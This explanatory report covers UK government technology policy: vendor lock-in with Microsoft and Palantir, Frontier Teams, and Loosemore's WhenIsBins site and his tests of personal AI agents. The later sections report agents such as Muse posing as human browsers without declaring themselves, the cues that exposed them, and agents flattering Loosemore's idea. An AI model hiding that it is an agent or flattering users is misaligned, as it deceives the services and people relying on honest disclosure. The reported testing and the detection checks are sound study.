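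Bill McCluggage, a deputy chief information officer for the government until 2012, thinks the attention to Palantir misses the larger problem, which is Microsoft's "vice-like grip" on government IT (*Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*). The widely available platforms that replace tools like Redbox come from companies of this kind. If civil servants who used Redbox move to Copilot, they will probably get a better assistant, but government will depend on Microsoft for one more thing. Loosemore's warning against buying chatbots piecemeal is about a different problem, scattering tools around an organisation without redesigning its work.

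The committee wanted strong remedies, including what it called a "period of over-correction". Computer Weekly reports that they include a published dashboard of cloud contracts with their break clauses and licensing terms, a legal duty to prefer open source tools to proprietary ones, and a minimum share of departments' technology budgets for British start-ups and smaller firms. The dashboard would be cheap and useful. The preference for open source would help only departments that have people who can run the software. Other departments would depend on whichever contractor maintains the code instead of on a vendor.

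The share for British firms has a different purpose. The committee feared that foreign governments could exploit the dependence, for instance if the United States used its Cloud Act to demand data from an American provider. Loosemore's 2018 rule does not address this risk, because it applies regardless of a supplier's nationality. A department could understand AWS thoroughly, buy it directly at a good price, and still be exposed to an American court. Andrew Greenway, Loosemore's colleague and the co-author of *The Radical How*, discusses the subject in the 2026 book *Digital Sovereignty*, but Greenway's views are not necessarily Loosemore's.

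### Palantir and the NHS

In 2023 Palantir, a US data analytics company, won a contract to provide the NHS with the Federated Data Platform, which connects health data to help professionals make decisions. The contract is worth £330 million over seven years, according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026). Palantir and its partners have won about $750 million of UK government contracts since 2020, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. The committee asked ministers to explain why one of these, a £240 million defence contract, had gone to Palantir without competition.

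MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use a break clause in Palantir's NHS contract in February 2027, and then either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. They did not think the technology was unique. Palantir sells what the committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls "middleware", software that connects other systems, and other companies can provide it. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, argued in Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* that the company could be replaced.

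Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK, answered that the company had won the contract in a competition and that cancelling it now could disrupt patients' care, according to Particle News' *UK MPs find Palantir an unacceptable weakness in public sector*. The competition is a defence against a charge of favouritism but not against concerns about lock-in, since a customer can choose a supplier fairly and still be unable to leave. Onwurah can be right that the market offers alternatives even if Mosley is right that hospitals cannot switch to one quickly, but if leaving would endanger care, the NHS is already locked in.

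The timetable supports Mosley to some extent. The committee reported in June 2026 and asked for a costed exit plan by the end of the year, which would have left about two months before the break. Few organisations could replace a national data platform in that time. But the NHS signed the contract in 2023, and a break clause is of little use to a customer that has not prepared for it. Preparation takes staff who understand what the platform does, where its data come from and what a successor would need. Loosemore wanted government to keep this understanding when it buys, although he did not mention Palantir in 2018 and applying his argument to this contract is an inference.

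It is less certain that the NHS could build a replacement itself. The committee found that contractors accounted for 40% of digital staff costs and earned three times as much as civil servants, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). If contractors built an "in-house" platform and then left, the NHS would repeat the original mistake at its own expense.

In a cautious first reply in October, the government agreed to develop a strategy to end lock-in by strengthening its internal capacity and using more open standards, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). By then the committee had changed its name and ministers had abolished DSIT. The government neither promised to use the break clause in Palantir's contract nor ruled it out, but it gave more detail about which engineers could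 see data through the platform.

In November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that the government would start a new tender in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). This is a compromise, because the government could have ended the contract in 2027 or let it run to 2031. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers had kept Palantir for two more years when they could have ended the deal. Those years are useful if the NHS spends them learning how its own platform works. Otherwise it will write the next tender knowing little more than it did in 2023, and Palantir will know far more about the system than any rival or the NHS itself.

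### The government's own rules

The government's Digital Sourcing Strategy, due at the end of March 2026, was to set out something like Loosemore's rule for when officials should build technology and when they should buy it. Murray's letter paused the strategy. Global Government Forum reports that the minister preferred to have a commercial team renegotiate large technology contracts rather than write more guidance. Renegotiation can save money quickly and get government better terms from its existing suppliers, but it leaves departments without a common way to decide whether to depend on those suppliers.

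Guidance from June 2026 applies a public interest test to outsourcing contracts of £1 million or more. Even where such a test covers IT, a threshold based on price selects different contracts from Loosemore's rule. A department might pay far less than £1 million for a model that helps decide benefit claims, but it should want to keep that system under close control.

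## What do government teams need in order to use and govern AI?

Now that departments make most of their own technology decisions, the results depend on their staff. In November 2026 Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the UK's most senior civil servant, proposed giving some of those staff much more freedom to use AI. Loosemore replied three days later with a list of what they would need.

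### Frontier Teams

In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, Romeo (2026) argued that the civil service of tomorrow "must look very different". Her main idea was *Frontier Teams*, small teams inside departments that would have explicit licence to redesign public services and the internal processes behind them, instead of only automating what officials already do. "Appropriate guardrails" would be the overriding principle.

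Romeo also credited the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, the founding document of the modern civil service, with establishing the generalist. Loosemore's version of a Frontier Team departs from that tradition because it depends on specialists.

Loosemore agrees with almost all of the lecture. In his reply, he asks for four things: guardrails that let AI build safely, small teams of experts from different professions, the authority to release what they build, and a mandate to learn how AI agents use their services. He warns the teams against spending a new £50 million AI fund from the Budget on "a chatbot here and a copilot licence there". The fund is well under 1% of what the public sector spends on digital technology each year. Split between departments, it would buy a lot of licences and change very little. It would achieve more if spent on something every department could reuse, such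 as the guardrails.

Loosemore uses "guardrails" to mean government's standards in a form that AI can build on. The Service Standard, which tells teams how to build a good public service, and the Technology Code of Practice are documents for people to read. Loosemore wants government to turn them into shared platforms covering everything from privacy and plain English to secure code and identity checks. Government's best people would run these platforms and keep changing them. Without the platforms, he expects AI to produce "lots of fast, inconsistent services that nobody can safely run".

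This request matters more now that the spend controls have ended. GDS could once refuse money to a team that ignored the standards, but it no longer can for ordinary spending. Teams may still follow a standard if it comes as a ready-made component that is easier to use than to avoid. But this may not work, since many departments refused to use GOV.UK Pay, which was also ready-made.

Loosemore says least about the authority to release services, but a team that can build something in a week gains little if it then waits six months for permission. He also wants the teams to be bold and rework some of the services people rely on most. Romeo had pointed out that only four in ten people trust the civil service, and Loosemore thinks small, safe pilots won't win that trust back.

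This ambition is hard to reconcile with the first request. Loosemore would let teams work freely on mainstream services once the right guardrails are in place, but most of these do not exist yet, and ministers may be keener to announce a new service than to wait for them. The Department for Work and Pensions got into trouble with Universal Credit partly because it adopted a new method before it had the skills to use it.

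### WhenIsBins

Much of Loosemore's advice comes from building WhenIsBins, a website that tells people when to put their bins out. The UK has 361 councils that collect bins, and each publishes the dates in its own way. On WhenIsBins' *Bin collection dates by postcode*, visitors enter a postcode and choose an address, and the site looks up the dates on the council's website. Loosemore used large language models to collect the data and write all the code.

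The models relied heavily on the GOV.UK Design System, a library of page patterns, components and code for public services. Loosemore says the site was clear and accessible because people had already spent years researching what works. This is also a good argument for in-house capability, though he doesn't make it himself. If each department had paid its own contractor to do that research, much of it would probably have stayed inside separate projects, and models would have no common library to use.

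Loosemore blamed his worst mistakes on having no colleagues. A user researcher would have asked who has trouble finding out their collection dates. He spent several evenings on one council's odd street search because nobody warned him it was a dead end. He concluded that AI makes a small team dramatically faster but does not replace the arguments a good team has on its first day.

WhenIsBins is much easier to build than most government services. It repeats public information, makes no payments and does not need to identify its users. Loosemore says the worst result of a wrong date is an overflowing bin. A benefits service has to establish a claimant's identity, match the claimant to older records, apply the law and deal with appeals. GOV.UK Verify failed for some people at the matching stage, and better web pages would not have helped them.

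The site also leaves the councils' own systems unchanged, a limitation it shares with many of GDS's showcase services. WhenIsBins is therefore good evidence that AI has made the front end of a simple service cheap to build, but little evidence about the older, more expensive systems behind benefits or tax. Loosemore also built it partly as a sales tool, to show Public Digital's clients how language models change the way services are made.

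### What the agents did

WhenIsBins is also meant to let Loosemore observe *personal AI agents*, which are programs built on language models that use websites and other services on a person's behalf. Someone might ask an agent to watch their inbox for train tickets and claim compensation whenever a train is late. Loosemore expects agents to send public services far more claims and appeals, because they will complete tedious forms that people might abandon.

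Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. *Here be dragons* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people there had signed up by late October, and that a quarter of them used it on any given day. Very few people in the UK were using agents by then. Muse is so expensive to run that Meta does not plan to scale it up fully until it is ten times more cost-efficient. Loosemore guessed that this might take a year, and wanted public services to use the time to prepare.

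Loosemore (2026) describes a very small first trial of Muse in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*. Muse was not available in the UK, so he asked a friend in the United States to have it find the bin collection dates for the friend's brother, who lives in the UK. Muse could have used the site's API, an interface meant for other software, but it went through the web pages as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent. Amazon had publicly given this lack of transparency as its reason for blocking Muse.

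Loosemore then ran a fuller test over three days in early October, described in *How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026). He sent Muse through a bin-day lookup and recorded what the site could observe, including the internet address, what the browser reported about its hardware, and the timing of clicks and typing. For comparison, he did the same lookup by hand on three desktop browsers and an Android phone. He then tested Instinct, another commercial agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source framework that he ran with four models in turn.

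Loosemore's first rule for spotting Muse failed. In five browser sessions, Muse's requests never included its name, and its connections appeared to come from ordinary homes in southern California. The site could identify Muse only after the page had loaded. A script then found that Muse's browser was drawing its graphics in software, whereas every human visitor's device reported a real graphics card. The way Muse clicked and typed also identified it.

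When Loosemore let Muse choose its own method, however, it used the API every time. It also identified itself, as requested in the API guide. A team may therefore learn more about the agents using its service by providing a suitable interface and asking them to identify themselves than by trying to detect agents that hide what they are.

Loosemore called this "quick and dirty research", since it involved one person, one account for each commercial agent and one machine running OpenClaw. Agents don't get blocked for asking about bins, so Muse's openness here doesn't show how it would behave where declaring itself might lead to a refusal. Muse also chose the web pages in September but the API in October, and it is hard to say why because the two trials had different users and probably different instructions. A department that relied on either result alone would have been misled, which is a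 fair argument for public bodies to run such tests themselves and keep repeating them.

Agents also differ in whether they disclose that they are AI. When Anthropic's Duet visits a website, it adds the label "claude-agent" to its browser's description of itself, and Anthropic has published how this works. Loosemore (2026), in *Duet is a polite agent*, called this good behaviour and hoped that Meta would copy it. Duet may be unusual, since the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which examined 30 widely used agents, found that most did not by default disclose to users or third parties that they were AI.

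### Know Your Agent

If agents do not have to declare themselves, a public service needs some other way to stay in control. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders dated 10 August, proposes three checks on every request that matters:

1. The service checks the digital signature of the company running the agent.
2. It checks that the person's permission covers this exact action and has not expired.
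3. It applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything irreversible.

If the request passes all three, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so they can see and challenge what the agent did in their name. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

By October, Loosemore had come to see part of this as idealised. In *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (2026), he accepted that services were already in an arms race with agents that hide what they are. An agent working through a person's own browser can look just like that person, so it never presents a signature to check.

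The third check still works despite this problem, because it limits the action no matter who requests it. A service that confirms a change of bank details with the account holder is safer whether the request came from the holder, an agent or a thief. Departments could start with this check without waiting for technology companies to agree on anything.

Loosemore's other answer was to give people a reason to have their agents declare themselves. On WhenIsBins, an agent using the API can ask its owner whether the council collected the bins and offer to report a missed collection. Under the site's instructions, an owner who agrees to be asked has not given permission to send a report. Loosemore didn't know whether the incentive would work.

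If a benefits office offered its best features only through an AI agent, people without one would get a worse service. An online shop can accept that, but government mostly cannot. This is a good reason for Loosemore's view that the rules for public services should not simply follow those for shopping.

Regulators were the first to respond to AI agents. In October, the four main UK digital regulators said that existing law still applies to agents, and on 16 November they urged firms launching them to talk to regulators "early and openly". Their main concern was harm to consumers. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) said he knew of no published government position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, and warned that waiting would leave technology companies to set the norms.

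### Using AI well

Loosemore's experiment with changes of address shows most clearly what first-hand skill adds. He wondered whether government should build a directory to help agents update a person's address with every public body. He put the idea to Muse, Duet, Instinct and OpenClaw, and all of them answered enthusiastically. He suspected they were just agreeing with him, so he wrote eight fictional house moves, worked out what good advice would be for each, and tested the agents on them.

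Loosemore (2026) reported in *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis* that the agents did not need the directory. Even those running the cheapest models gave good enough answers from web searches and their training. An AI model marked the answers, and the test covered the agents' advice, not whether they could complete the changes. Still, the test stopped him building something that nobody needed. A department unable to run such a test might have asked a supplier, which would have had a reason to say the directory was needed.

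The interviews did point to a more useful job for government, which is to decide who may act for a citizen in its own login system. Only government can decide this, not the companies that make the agents. All the agents answered in favour of being able to sign in through GOV.UK One Login on a person's behalf, but Instinct said One Login had no provision for such "delegated authority".

### Governing it

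Loosemore's rule is that government should use AI to build its services but, for now, not to run them. WhenIsBins runs on code that anyone can read and test, and it gives the same answer to the same question every time. Loosemore calls this kind of assurance "non-negotiable" for benefits, tax and health, partly for legal reasons.

The rule is clear enough for a minister to enforce, but it doesn't remove the need for experts. Ordinary code can make the same mistake every time it runs, and if a model wrote the code, somebody in the department still has to be able to find the mistake. The rule also doesn't cover officials who use an AI assistant to summarise a case before they decide it. A poor summary could change the decision even though the service itself would contain no language model.

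In the lecture, Romeo mentioned as history a legal principle that is relevant here. Since a Court of Appeal case in 1943, the law has treated officials' decisions as their minister's own. A minister who answers for a decision needs somebody who can explain how the department reached it, and that person has to understand any software that did part of the work.

None of Loosemore's four requests would give someone outside the team the authority to tell it to stop. The guardrails come closest, because a different group would maintain them, but guardrails that help a team build a service properly won't show whether the team should be building it at all.

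### Can government hire these people?

The most practical objection to this is that government cannot recruit such experts. The Institute for Government, a think tank, advised Romeo to start by setting out what sort of civil service she needed. It complained that, without the strategic workforce plan the government had promised, officials were making big decisions about people and skills with no sense of direction. Romeo's own reform programme has also bought outside help. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm* (2026) reported that Guidehouse Europe had won a £1.7 million contract to support it.

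Low pay is part of the problem, but government already pays high rates to contractors. MPs found in 2026 that contractors account for 40% of digital staff costs and earn three times as much as civil servants, which implies that they make up only about 18% of the digital workforce. Replacing them all with civil servants on ordinary pay would save about a quarter of the digital staff budget, enough to raise everyone's pay by roughly a third. Government could not do this in full, since many contractors have scarce skills and would not work for an ordinary salary. But the potential savings suggest that rigid pay rules are a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

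Loosemore told the Science and Technology Committee in 2018 that hard problems attract talented people. He was talking about government technology in general, and recent experience gives his claim some support. At the AI Engineer Europe conference in 2026, Mulgrew described a small central unit that sends outside technologists into departments with Number 10's backing. According to AI Engineer, about 0.7–0.8% of applicants succeed. Some of them stay in government and set up their own teams.

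Technical people do apply, at least to a unit like this one. But the unit also offers pay closer to market rates, freedom to choose problems and a selection process built around technical ability, so hard problems cannot be the only reason they apply. A job maintaining an old pensions system on standard civil service terms would be much harder to fill. The unit's success supports changing the terms of employment at least as much as it supports Loosemore's claim about motivation.

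AI that writes code might make the shortage less serious. Loosemore built WhenIsBins alone, with models doing all the programming, whereas a government team would once have needed several developers for a similar site. But he had been making public websites since the late 1990s. He knew which design library to use and which parts to keep AI out of, and he still missed problems that a user researcher would have caught. A beginner with the same tools might have made a site that looked just as good, but understood less about what was wrong with it.

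In 2018, Loosemore thought the skill government could possibly do without was basic coding, which AI now supplies. Departments will probably need fewer programmers for each service, but they will need experienced people to decide what to build and to check the models' output. Those people are the hardest to hire, and private companies with the same AI tools will want them too.
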